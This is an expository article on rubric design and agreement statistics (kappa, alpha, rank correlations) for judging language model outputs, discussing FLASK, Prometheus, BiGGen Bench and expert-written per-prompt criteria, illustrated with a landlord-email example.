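# Fine-grained rubrics for evaluating language model responses

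## What a scoring rubric is and how agreement is measured

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays and lab reports, and researchers now use them to evaluate large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For some tasks, a program can check a model's answer automatically, for example by checking a sum or testing whether code runs. A letter or a summary has no single correct version, so a judge has to read it. The judge may be a person (a human rater) or another language model (a model judge).

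The quickest way to score a response is to give the whole response one mark, say from 1 to 5. Suppose a user asks for an email of at most 150 words that asks a landlord to fix a leaking tap and says that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May. One model writes a courteous email of 120 words but leaves out the date. A second model includes the date but writes 190 words. Both emails could easily get a 3, and the marks wouldn't show that one email lacks the date and the other is too long. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, objects that a developer who sees only a single score doesn't know which requirements the response missed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, concede that a single score can still drive improvement by trial and error, but it doesn't show where the response failed.

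A second problem is that raters can disagree about which requirements matter most. One rater treats the word limit as firm and gives the dateless email a 4 and the long one a 2. Another thinks the landlord needs the date and gives the opposite scores. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, warn that raters may interpret an overall judgment such as the "quality" of an essay inconsistently. These two raters saw the same faults, so they would have agreed completely if each had judged the length and the date separately. Whoever sets the points for each requirement would still have to decide which matters more.

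### Two distinctions from education

Huynh and colleagues borrow two distinctions from the education researcher Susan Brookhart. The first is between holistic rubrics, where the judge applies all the criteria together and gives one mark, and analytic rubrics, where the judge considers each criterion separately. The second is between general rubrics, which fit many tasks, and task-specific rubrics, which fit only one.

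Whether a rubric is analytic or holistic is independent of whether it is general or task-specific. "Rate the organization from 1 to 5, then the tone from 1 to 5" is analytic and general. A holistic, task-specific rubric might describe a 5 as an email that names the tap, gives the date and keeps to 150 words, with the judge still recording a single mark.

General rubrics have an advantage in the classroom because students can read them before starting work, while a task-specific rubric would reveal the answer. Evaluators normally don't show the model the rubric, so they are freer to write down exactly what a good answer contains.

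Educators often reserve the word "rubric" for criteria that describe each level of performance, and call a list of yes/no items a checklist. People who evaluate language models use "rubric" for both. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, keeps this distinction by adding a third level, "atomic", below holistic and analytic. An atomic criterion is a minimal statement that is either true of the response or not, so the judge only answers yes or no. For example, "The email has at most 150 words" is atomic, but "The email is concise" is not, because an email can be more or less concise.

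### The ladder of granularity

Granularity means both how finely a rubric divides quality and how closely it fits the particular prompt, which are the two distinctions Brookhart draws. In practice, evaluators choose among roughly five levels of granularity.

| Rung | Where the criteria apply | What the judge decides about the landlord email |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | Everywhere | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? |
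| General axes | Every prompt | Is it accurate? Is it complete? Does it communicate well? |
| Skill-specific | Every prompt that needs the skill | How concise is it, from 1 to 5, given a description of each level? |
| Shared by a cluster | Similar prompts, such as requests for a repair or a refund | Does it make clear what the recipient should do? |
| Instance-specific | This prompt only | Does it have at most 150 words? Does it ask the landlord to fix the leaking tap? Does it say that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May? |

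Dhole compared four of these levels of specificity on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The judges used no rubric, five general axes (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following), 37 criteria shared by clusters of prompts, or criteria specific to each query. The skill-specific level comes from *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which attaches a fixed 1-to-5 rubric to each named skill.

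As a rubric becomes more specific, work moves from the judge to the rubric's writer. A judge with no rubric has to realize that the date matters. A judge who is checking "completeness" has a hint, but still has to find the date in the prompt. With the most specific rubric, the writer has already done this. The risk of error also moves to the writer. If the writer forgets the criterion about the date, a judge who follows the rubric faithfully will pass an email that doesn't include the date. An email could also insult the landlord and still get full marks, as long as it satisfies all three criteria in the bottom row.

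The middle rungs of the ladder could be ordered differently, since "concise, on any prompt" isn't obviously coarser than "clear about what the recipient should do, on requests". A bigger difficulty is that moving along the ladder usually changes several things at once. Huynh and colleagues use the InfoBench dataset, in which experts scored the same responses in two ways. The holistic scores run from 1 to 5 under a general rubric, and the analytic scores are yes/no answers to questions about the particular instruction. The two methods therefore differ in the number of judgments, how specific the criteria are to the prompt, and the scale. If one method produces better agreement, we can't tell from the comparison alone which of these differences is responsible.

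### Who agrees with whom

"Agreement" in this field means three things. Human agreement is how closely human raters match each other. Judge–human agreement is how closely a model judge matches the humans. Inter-judge agreement is how closely model judges match each other.

Agreement among humans limits how closely a model judge can be expected to match them. If two careful people often differ over whether an email is polite, no judge can consistently agree with both. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore treats the reliability of its human graders as the ceiling for judge–human agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does the same. Five annotators labeled the same items, forming ten pairs, and the researchers compared each model judge's agreement with the humans to the range of agreement across those pairs.

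Inter-judge agreement is much easier to measure because it needs no people, and it can differ sharply from human agreement on the same material. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three language models on essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and recomputed it with each answer left out in turn. The humans' figure stayed between 0.23 and 0.49, and the models' between 0.67 and 0.82. One examiner accounted for much of the gap, since the other two alone reached 0.76. The models' figure shows only that they score similarly, and they could all be lenient in the same way.

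### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It works for any set of labels and is easy to understand, so nearly everyone reports it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, find two serious faults in it. First, agreement gets harder as the number of categories grows, so 80% is easier to reach on a yes/no criterion than on a five-point scale. Second, 0% is not a sensible baseline, because two raters who labeled the items without reading them would still agree some of the time.

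Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall share of "met" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It suits two raters who sort items into categories, typically "met" and "not met".

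Suppose two raters check 100 landlord emails against the criterion "the email is polite". Each marks 90 as met, and they agree on 84.

| | Second rater: met | Second rater: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: met | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First rater: not met | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance they would both say "met" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "not met" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each rater had marked 50 emails as met and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68.

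The kappa of 0.11 is a better guide than the 84% raw agreement to how well the raters agree on which emails are impolite. Each rater marked ten emails as impolite, but only two of those were the same, and random marking would have produced one match on average.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this pattern in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the counts so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The 95% confidence interval around the original 0.18 ran from −0.02 to 0.38, so a rare category makes kappa imprecise as well as low.

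Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain the drop using the medical sense of reliability, which is a measurement's ability to tell patients apart. When almost all the patients are alike, a small amount of error outweighs the differences between them. Kappas from criteria with very different pass rates therefore aren't comparable. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for the customary kappa labels ("slight", "substantial" and so on) somewhat arbitrary, so the labels shouldn't be relied on heavily either. Rao and Callison-Burch had two model judges check reports from AI research tools against several hundred yes/no criteria. The judges matched on 78.5% of verdicts, a smaller share than the two raters in the politeness example, yet kappa was 0.53. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of only about 54%.

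### What to report when most verdicts are "met"

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one verdict dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because the validation sets were skewed on purpose, and reports percent agreement with two substitutes for kappa. One is PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), which sets chance agreement at one half when there are two categories. The other is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided. For the politeness verdicts, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.80, while kappa is 0.11. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the researchers preferred kappa to the F1 score because they expected one verdict to dominate.

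For yes/no verdicts, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 84%. It is probably better to report percent agreement alongside chance-corrected figures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, so that a reader who sees a high number next to a low one can suspect a skew. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend separate figures for agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no". These were 94% and 22% for the dogs, and they are 91% and 20% for the emails.

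Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the categories, giving each equal weight however rare it is. For the "not met" category, F1 combines precision (how many of the judge's "not met" verdicts are right) with recall (how many of the true "not met" cases the judge finds). Vanbelle and colleagues point out that a category's F1 equals the agreement on that category, so macro F1 for the emails is the average of the same two figures, 0.56. It suits met/not-met or other unordered verdicts when one set of labels counts as the truth and the rare failures matter.

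A judge that marked all 100 emails as polite would agree with the second rater on 90 of them, more than the first rater did. But it would never find a failure, so its kappa would be 0 and its macro F1 would be 0.47. Macro F1 isn't corrected for chance, so a judge can score 0.47 here without distinguishing polite emails from impolite ones. Readers need to know this to interpret the 0.56.

Whichever statistic researchers choose, they need to calculate it for each criterion, because an average can hide a criterion with poor agreement. In the study of clinical safety evaluations, three model judges applied seven criteria to responses written for users who showed signs of psychosis. The average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

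### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form takes two raters, who both rate everything, and counts all disagreements alike. Evaluations of language models often have five raters with gaps in their coverage, and scales on which a 4 is nearly a 5. Krippendorff's alpha copes with all of that. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

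α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if scores were matched to items at random. The user chooses how to count a mismatch. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same. For a numerical scale, the mismatch is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff gives an example in which four observers rate twelve items on five values, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers, because most of the disagreements are between values that are close together. A reported alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

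Kappa also has a weighted form for ordered scores. The study on scientific laws uses quadratic weights, which again penalize a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

For two raters and yes/no verdicts, alpha and kappa are nearly the same, and alpha for the politeness verdicts is 0.12. They differ more when the raters have different standards. Suppose the first rater marks 98 emails as polite and the second only 82, and they still agree on 84. Alpha stays at 0.12 because it pools everyone's verdicts to estimate chance, while kappa, which allows for each rater's style, rises to 0.17. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this disqualifying because a systematic difference between raters is evidence of unreliability and should not improve the score. Vanbelle and colleagues see the allowance for each rater's style as a reason why kappa is often recommended for studies of different raters.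 Hayes and Krippendorff's objection seems stronger when a new judge is supposed to replace an old one, because the comparison should then detect differences in strictness.

### Rank correlations

Sometimes only the order matters, as when a developer wants to know which of several models writes the best emails. Spearman's correlation replaces each rater's scores with ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of responses that the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Both measures run from −1 to 1, but they can give different values for the same rankings. If two raters rank four emails identically except for one swap of neighbors, Spearman's correlation is 0.80 and Kendall's tau is 0.67.

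These measures suit ordered scales and total scores. They are of little use on a single yes/no criterion, where almost all scores are tied. Huynh and colleagues chose tau over kappa because model judges tend to use a scale differently from people, bunching or shifting their scores, and a shift does not affect tau.

Correlations can therefore be perfect even when two graders never give the same mark. Suppose a human gives four emails 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a model judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both correlations are 1, but with a pass mark of 3, the human passes three emails and the judge passes two. To guard against this, *BenGER* reports correlations to measure agreement on ordering, the average size of the gap between judge and human scores to measure differences in strictness, and kappa to measure agreement on pass/fail decisions.

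### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics concern reliability, which is how consistent scores are across raters, repeated runs or items. Validity is how well the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Judges who scored the landlord email only by counting its words would agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure whether the email tells the landlord that the tap leaks. Rao and Callison-Burch accept this limit for their own software, which computes many of the statistics above, and write that consistency "cannot establish construct validity".

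Researchers can test validity by altering a response in a way that should change the verdict and checking whether it does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with seven model judges, and also made superficial changes that should not have affected the verdict. They compared the judges at settings where verdicts were at least 0.90 stable under the superficial changes. Stability was 0.945, but responsiveness to the changes that mattered was only 0.319. The judges tended to detect edits that broadened a claim's scope but largely missed edits that stated a claim more strongly.

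## Skill taxonomies and the choice of skills for each prompt

Giving a separate mark for each skill that a prompt calls for recovers detail that a single mark hides. An email to a landlord calls for brevity and attention to instructions, while a math problem calls for sound reasoning and the layout of the paragraphs hardly matters. *FLASK*, which researchers at the Korean university KAIST and their collaborators published in 2023, scores each response on three skills, chosen for the prompt from a fixed list of twelve.

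### FLASK's twelve skills

Ye and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier taxonomy of question answering and reading comprehension. They grouped the skills under four broader abilities.

| Ability | Skill | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Logical robustness | Reasoning that covers edge cases and doesn't contradict itself |
| | Logical correctness | The right final answer, where there is one |
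| | Logical efficiency | No redundant steps |
| Background knowledge | Factuality | Accurate information with evidence behind it |
| | Commonsense understanding | A sound grasp of how the everyday world works |
| Problem handling | Comprehension | Meeting the prompt's stated and implied requirements |
| | Insightfulness | Original ideas or perspectives |
| | Completeness | Enough breadth and detail |
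| | Metacognition | Admitting uncertainty and the model's own limits |
| User alignment | Readability | Clear organization |
| | Conciseness | No unnecessary information |
| | Harmlessness | No bias, and attention to the user's safety |

In the rubric for comprehension, a 5 means the response fulfills every requirement, a 4 means it misses minor ones, and a 2 means it misses major ones. The landlord email without the date could therefore get a 4 or a 2, depending on whether the judge thinks the date is minor. The two raters who disagreed about the date under holistic scoring could disagree about it here too.

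Some of the rubrics also combine separate qualities. To get full marks for factuality, a response must provide reliable evidence or citations as well as be accurate, so an accurate answer with no sources can't get full marks. Full marks for harmlessness require the response to state the risks explicitly, which a harmless answer may have no reason to do.

### How each prompt gets its skills

The evaluation set has 1,740 prompts from 122 existing datasets, although an appendix gives the figures as 1,700 and 120. The prompts include everyday requests, exam questions, programming exercises and chess puzzles. Every prompt has a reference answer. Where the source dataset had none, the researchers used one from GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was also their main judge.

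GPT-4 also labeled each prompt with its three most essential skills, after reading the prompt, its reference answer, and descriptions of all twelve skills. Ye and colleagues had first set no limit, but GPT-4 then chose readability and comprehension for most prompts, including logic problems where readability hardly matters. They shuffled the descriptions each time because GPT-4's choices depended on their order.

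Because each response is scored on at most three skills, it can fail at a fourth without losing any marks. If GPT-4 picked comprehension, conciseness and readability for the landlord email, a clear, concise email containing a bigoted remark could still score well.

GPT-4 also assigned each prompt to one of ten domains, such as history or coding, and to one of five difficulty levels. The levels depend on how much knowledge the prompt requires, from simple everyday knowledge to professional expertise.

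Human raters checked these labels on 200 prompts. They accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels, and their difficulty ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.774 with GPT-4's. Raters rejected a skill by entering "N/A" when scoring it, so the high acceptance rate for skills means that GPT-4 rarely chose an irrelevant skill, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 left out a skill that mattered more. The raters agreed only moderately with one another on difficulty, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.540.

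### Scoring and skill profiles

The judge receives the prompt, the reference answer, the response and the three rubrics. It comments on each skill and then scores all three in the same reply. The researchers average each model's scores by skill to produce its profile, and they can also average by domain or difficulty.

Skill profiles can show differences that an overall average would hide. Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on conversations with GPT-3.5, averaged 4.65 for readability, close to GPT-3.5's 4.86, but 2.26 for logical robustness, well below GPT-3.5's 3.94. Vicuna had learned much more of GPT-3.5's presentation than of its reasoning.

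A profile also depends on the judge. When Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4 as judge, the open models scored much closer to the proprietary ones in logical thinking and factuality. The human raters had found a large gap, so Ye and colleagues kept GPT-4.

### Does scoring by skill bring the judge closer to people?

The main reliability test used the same 200 prompts and responses from four models: GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. Ten KAIST students from a range of fields scored the responses, with three students assigned to each prompt. They used the skill rubrics and saw the reference answers but not the models' names. Ye and colleagues then measured how closely several versions of the GPT-4 judge matched the human scores.

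| What GPT-4 did | Spearman correlation with humans | Pearson correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall score, with a reference answer | 0.641 | 0.673 |
| Scored each skill (full FLASK method) | 0.680 | 0.732 |
| Scored each skill without the rubric | 0.646 | 0.696 |
| Scored each skill without first giving reasons | 0.634 | 0.683 |
| Scored each skill without the reference answer | 0.516 | 0.566 |

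Skill scoring also raised the Spearman correlation for two weaker judges, from 0.360 to 0.424 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.352 to 0.432 for Claude. The Pearson correlation for GPT-3.5 barely changed (0.450 and 0.449).

Ye and colleagues conclude that finer evaluation makes model judges more reliable, but their comparison probably favors skill scoring. The human raters gave no overall score, so the researchers copied the judge's overall score to every skill and compared it with the humans' skill scores. If the raters gave an email 5 for readability, 3 for comprehension and 4 for conciseness, and the judge gave it 4 overall, the comparison would treat the judge's score as a 4 for all three skills. Even a perfect overall judge would be penalized for not distinguishing them.

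Skill scores can also correlate with human scores without reflecting the quality of individual responses. In GPT-4's scores for the full dataset, all eight models averaged above 4.5 for readability, while their averages for logical robustness ranged from 2.26 to 4.22. If human scores follow the same pattern, a judge who never read the responses would still correlate with people to some extent by always giving high marks for readability and middling marks for logical robustness.

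The version without the rubric limits this worry. That judge still scored each skill, so it had the same built-in advantage, yet its Spearman correlation was only 0.005 higher than the overall score's. Most of the gain came with the descriptions of the score levels. These may have helped the judge assess the responses, or only shown it which skills tend to get high marks. It would have been fairer to compare the overall score with the average of each rater's three skill scores, or to ask the raters for an overall score as well.

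In the table, removing the reference answer lowered the Spearman correlation by 0.164, nearly five times as much as removing the rubric. A judge with skill rubrics but no reference answer did much worse than a judge that had a reference answer and gave a single overall score. Part of this may be because the human raters could see the reference answers, so removing them left the judge with less information than the raters had. Still, this experiment suggests that good reference answers are a better choice than good skill rubrics for someone who can write only one of the two.

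All of these models date from 2023. Vicuna and Alpaca are small by current standards, and the judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A current judge can solve more of the problems itself, so it may depend less on the reference answer, and these effect sizes may not hold for today's models.

### Which skills human raters agree on

Agreement among the three raters, reported in an appendix, varied widely by skill. Alpha was 0.488 overall, but 0.730 for logical correctness, 0.424 for factuality, 0.296 for both comprehension and conciseness, and 0.089 for readability. Naming a skill and describing its five levels did not ensure that raters scored it alike.

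Ye and colleagues suggest that the user alignment skills are more subjective. That is consistent with the lower alphas for readability and conciseness, but harmlessness is in the same group and had an alpha of 0.552. The alpha for readability may also be lower because nearly all the responses were readable. A lopsided sample lowered kappa in the same way in the dogs' eye examinations.

GPT-4 was far more consistent with itself than the human raters were with each other. Over three runs with some randomness in its output, its alpha was 0.835 overall but only 0.329 for readability. When the researchers compared three different judges (GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4), alpha fell to 0.471, about the human level. People had trouble agreeing on matters of taste, but these judges agreed least on logical robustness (0.339, compared with 0.470 for readability). Ye and colleagues put this down to differences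 in the judges' own reasoning ability.

### FLASK-Hard and the padding test

FLASK-Hard is a set of 89 expert-level prompts, including advanced mathematics and chess positions with a checkmate in one move. FLASK also tried instance-specific rubrics on this set. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions for each prompt, each tied to one of the prompt's skills, and the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant ones by hand. The judge then scored the response from 1 to 5 on each subquestion.

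Scores for reasoning and knowledge dropped on these prompts. GPT-4's average for logical correctness fell from 4.22 on the full set to 3.00 on FLASK-Hard, and GPT-3.5's fell from 3.77 to 2.30. Scores on the same prompts were lower overall with the subquestions than with the skill rubrics. Ye and colleagues explain that a response has to meet a more specific requirement, so being generally good isn't enough.

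The FLASK paper used FLASK-Hard to test for verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to reward longer answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote its own answers to be wordier with the same content, and the paper measured how often the judge's score stayed the same. This happened least often with a single overall mark, more often with skill rubrics and most often with subquestions.

The ranking is plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. For the FLASK rubrics, the researchers left out completeness and conciseness, since those scores ought to depend on length. They made no such exclusion for the overall judge, whose instructions told it to consider "depth" and "level of detail", so it may have raised the score of a padded answer by following them. A judge that gave every answer a 2 would also pass this test perfectly. Ye and colleagues compared their judge with human scores for the skill rubrics but didn't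 extend the human evaluation to subquestions across the full set.

### From twelve rubrics to one for each prompt

FLASK's list is short enough to reuse everywhere, but a user may care about something that isn't on it, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. In *PROMETHEUS*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to apply whatever rubric the user supplies. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. The researchers used these 100,000 examples to train the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

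On 45 test cases, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With so few cases, Prometheus and GPT-4 are effectively tied. The test set also excluded coding and math questions, where GPT-4 was harder to match.

The Prometheus paper also reports results for a comparison model trained only on FLASK's twelve rubrics. Training on varied rubrics helped Prometheus apply new ones. On custom rubrics that neither model had seen, its scores correlated at 0.860 with the target scores GPT-4 was given when it generated the test cases, against 0.454 for the comparison model. Training on FLASK's rubrics alone helped the comparison model on FLASK's own prompts, where its correlation was 0.517 and that of Prometheus was 0.467. The custom test favored Prometheus in one respect, because GPT-4 had generated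 the test cases by the same procedure as the training data for Prometheus.

The reference answer also mattered. For a smaller version of Prometheus tested on unseen rubrics, training without reference answers lowered the correlation with GPT-4's scores from 0.847 to 0.626, while training without rubrics lowered it only to 0.745. On the Vicuna Bench, an outside set of 80 prompts, the two omissions had about the same effect, lowering the correlation from 0.457 to 0.349 without reference answers and to 0.355 without rubrics. These results don't show how either omission affects agreement with people.

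*The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives every prompt its own rubric. It covers nine capabilities, including planning, safety, tool use and theory of mind (working out what other people think and feel), divided into 77 tasks with 765 prompts. Each prompt has a reference answer, one criterion and a description of each score. For one prompt, the criterion is whether the response predicts that a character will cite a friend's past experience to talk the friend out of breaking a castle. People wrote half of the prompts, GPT-4 drafted the rest from those examples, and the coauthors checked one another's work.

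FLASK defined its skills first and then used GPT-4 to match them to prompts from existing datasets. BiGGen Bench chose a capability, wrote a prompt to test it, and then wrote a criterion for that prompt. The capability labels serve mainly to organize the results, and the judge uses the criterion to know what to look for.

BiGGen Bench also compares three kinds of criteria using two model judges. As expected, scores based on prompt-specific criteria matched human scores best. Unexpectedly, FLASK's skill criteria did worse than coarse, general ones, which contradicts FLASK's result. BiGGen Bench suggests that FLASK's criteria may suit the prompts FLASK matched them to but fit other prompts poorly.

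The contradiction could also arise because the human scores measured different things. FLASK's raters scored skills, so a judge given the skill rubrics had the same task as the raters. In BiGGen Bench, each response has one score for how well it does what the prompt was written to test. A general quality score is probably closer to that than a score for a skill such as logical efficiency. If so, each experiment partly favored the judge whose rubric was closest to the raters' task, and neither shows which level of granularity is best in general.

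### Taxonomies since 2025

Newer taxonomies differ widely in size, partly because researchers build them from different source material. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on language models into 14 capability domains and 91 subskills, arranged in three layers from primitive to integrative. Language and reasoning each feature in more than a fifth of the papers, while six domains appear in fewer than 2%. The taxonomy shows which domains receive little evaluation. It also records which domains researchers study together, but that doesn't show that a model's abilities in those domains rise and fall together.

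*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead derives skills from scores. It applies factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated measurements, to a table of models' results on many tasks. The analysis yields eight skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and a "precision" skill for exact adherence to facts and figures. The paper presents eight as a workable compromise for its tasks, not as the correct number.

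In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let a model name the skills freely. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills needed for 9,523 benchmark questions, producing 13,276 different descriptions, which the researchers merged into 100 clusters. Three annotators judged 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.715. The acceptance rate is lower than FLASK's 95.22%, but asking annotators whether a question requires a skill is a more direct check than offering an "N/A" option on a scoring form.

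SkillEval then estimates each model's mastery of the 100 skills from its right and wrong answers, without a rubric or judge. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the skill estimates correlated at 0.96 on average. A rival method with unnamed dimensions reached at most 0.43, even after the researchers rotated its dimensions to align them. Fixing in advance which skills each question needs makes SkillEval's estimates stable, but that stability can't show that the 100 skills are distinct abilities. A list that arbitrarily split arithmetic into two skills could still produce stable estimates for both.

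### Are the skills separable?

Twelve skill scores are worth having only if they carry more information than one score. They can rise and fall together for two reasons. Models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, so even scores for separate skills will correlate. The judge's general impression may also influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. In FLASK's averages for the full set, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models on ten of the twelve skills. Either reason could explain this result, as could a bias toward its own responses, since GPT-4 was also the judge.

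FLASK's judge scores all three skills in one reply, so its score for one skill may influence its scores for the others, which is known as a halo effect. The prompt tells the judge to prevent this by keeping the scores "orthogonal", but the judge may fail to do so. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language model judges score one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects.

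*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of GPT-4o's scores for the correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style of responses. Correctness, completeness and style closely tracked the same hidden factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Conciseness did not track it closely. A stylish answer can easily be wrong, so the grouping of style with correctness looks like a halo effect, in which a judgment of one quality influences the scores for others. Alternatively, the stronger models in the sample may have written answers that were both more correct and better presented.

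*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to tell the two explanations apart, using essays that trained human raters had also scored. For the twelve model judges, the raw correlations between scores for different traits ran from 0.48 to 0.79, which the study attributes mostly to real differences between good and bad writers. It therefore fits a statistical model of the scores and measures halo by how much the remaining errors correlate across traits. This leftover correlation averaged 0.264 for the model judges, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. That average is about the same as the figure for high-halo human raters (about 0.26) and clearly higher than that for human raters on one set of essays, who showed almost no halo (0.00 to 0.07).

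Correlated criteria can still be useful, because work may occasionally fail one and meet the other. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses five criteria intended to be distinct. Over 210 attempts, the scores for data integrity and correct execution correlated at 0.74, and the five criteria probably measured two or three underlying qualities. Yet each criterion at some point added information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work.

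FLASK's results contain evidence that its judge distinguishes between skills rather than repeating a general opinion of each model. Across twelve models, average response length correlated strongly with insightfulness (0.76) and completeness (0.74), negatively with conciseness (−0.73), and hardly at all with logical correctness (0.15). Llama 2 70B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on insightfulness (3.56 to 3.28) but much lower on logical robustness (2.59 to 3.94).

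These are averages over many responses, though, so a judge could get them right and still confuse the skills within a single response. A more direct test would be to insert a factual error into a well-organized answer and see whether the readability score drops along with the factuality score.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, studied the internal activity of two model judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as they scored news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Experts who scored the same summaries had distinguished between the four criteria, while crowd workers had scored them almost interchangeably. The researchers broke the judges' activity down into features, patterns that switch on for some inputs and not others, and looked for those that tracked the experts' scores. Each criterion had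 its own set of features, so the judges, like the experts, distinguished between the criteria internally.

The judges' scores reflected this information poorly. Simple statistical models using a few dozen features usually matched the experts better than the judge's own score did. For coherence, Gemma's alpha with the experts rose from 0.500 to 0.681, and for fluency from −0.419 to 0.558. The statistical models had the advantage of being trained on the experts' scores, so they could learn how the experts used the scale. Even so, the judges contained the information needed to score the criteria separately, but lost some of it before giving a score.

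## Rubrics that experts write for a single prompt

BiGGen Bench gives each prompt one criterion of its own, so the judge doesn't have to work out what a good answer needs. In several newer benchmarks, experts write a dozen or more criteria for each prompt and assign points to each criterion.

### From a prompt to a list of criteria

The expert first lists what the prompt explicitly requires. For the landlord email, these requirements are a request to fix the tap, the report on 3 May and the limit of 150 words. The expert then adds what the user would want but didn't mention. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) calls these implicit requirements, meaning points that a well-informed person would expect. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs even if nobody asked about them. A good email to the landlord should close politely and propose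 a time for the repair, because the landlord has to get into the flat to fix the tap.

Next, the author splits the requirements until a judge can decide each one separately. Suppose the first draft contains this criterion:

> Asks for a repair and says when the tenant reported the leak.

The email without the date meets half of this criterion. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which describes a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, requires each criterion to test one thing because a response could otherwise be right and wrong at once. The criterion also doesn't give the date, so a judge who sees only the criterion and the email would pass an email with the wrong date, such as 5 May. Both problems can be fixed by writing two criteria, "Asks the landlord to fix the leaking tap" and "States that the tenant reported the leak on 3 May". The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM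 Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommend splitting most criteria that contain "and" and including the answer, so that a criterion about naming Canada's capital also says that it is Ottawa.

A response can meet every requirement and still contain a harmful error, so the author also writes criteria with negative points. The judge marks such a criterion as met when the response contains the error it describes. In the landlord email, the most likely serious error is an invented detail, such as a claim that the leak has ruined the floor.

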